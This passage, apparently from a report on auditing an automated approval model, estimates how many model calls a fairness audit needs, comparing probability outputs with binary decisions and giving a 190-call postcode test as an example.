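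The totals for decisions are closer to a minimum than a safe estimate. A pair is settled only if both operators detect the difference, and if each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 64%. For the strictest comparison, correcting for testing 15 pairs in both directions would raise the number of trials required from 95 to about 170. Even without adding trials for either reason, an audit of 100 applicants would take about 41,000 calls with probabilities and 260,000 with decisions.

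Many questions can be answered without a ranking. To find out whether moving to a particular postcode would change one applicant's chances of approval, an auditor can collect 95 of the model's decisions on the original form and 95 on the same form with the new postcode. These 190 calls give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 60% to 40%.
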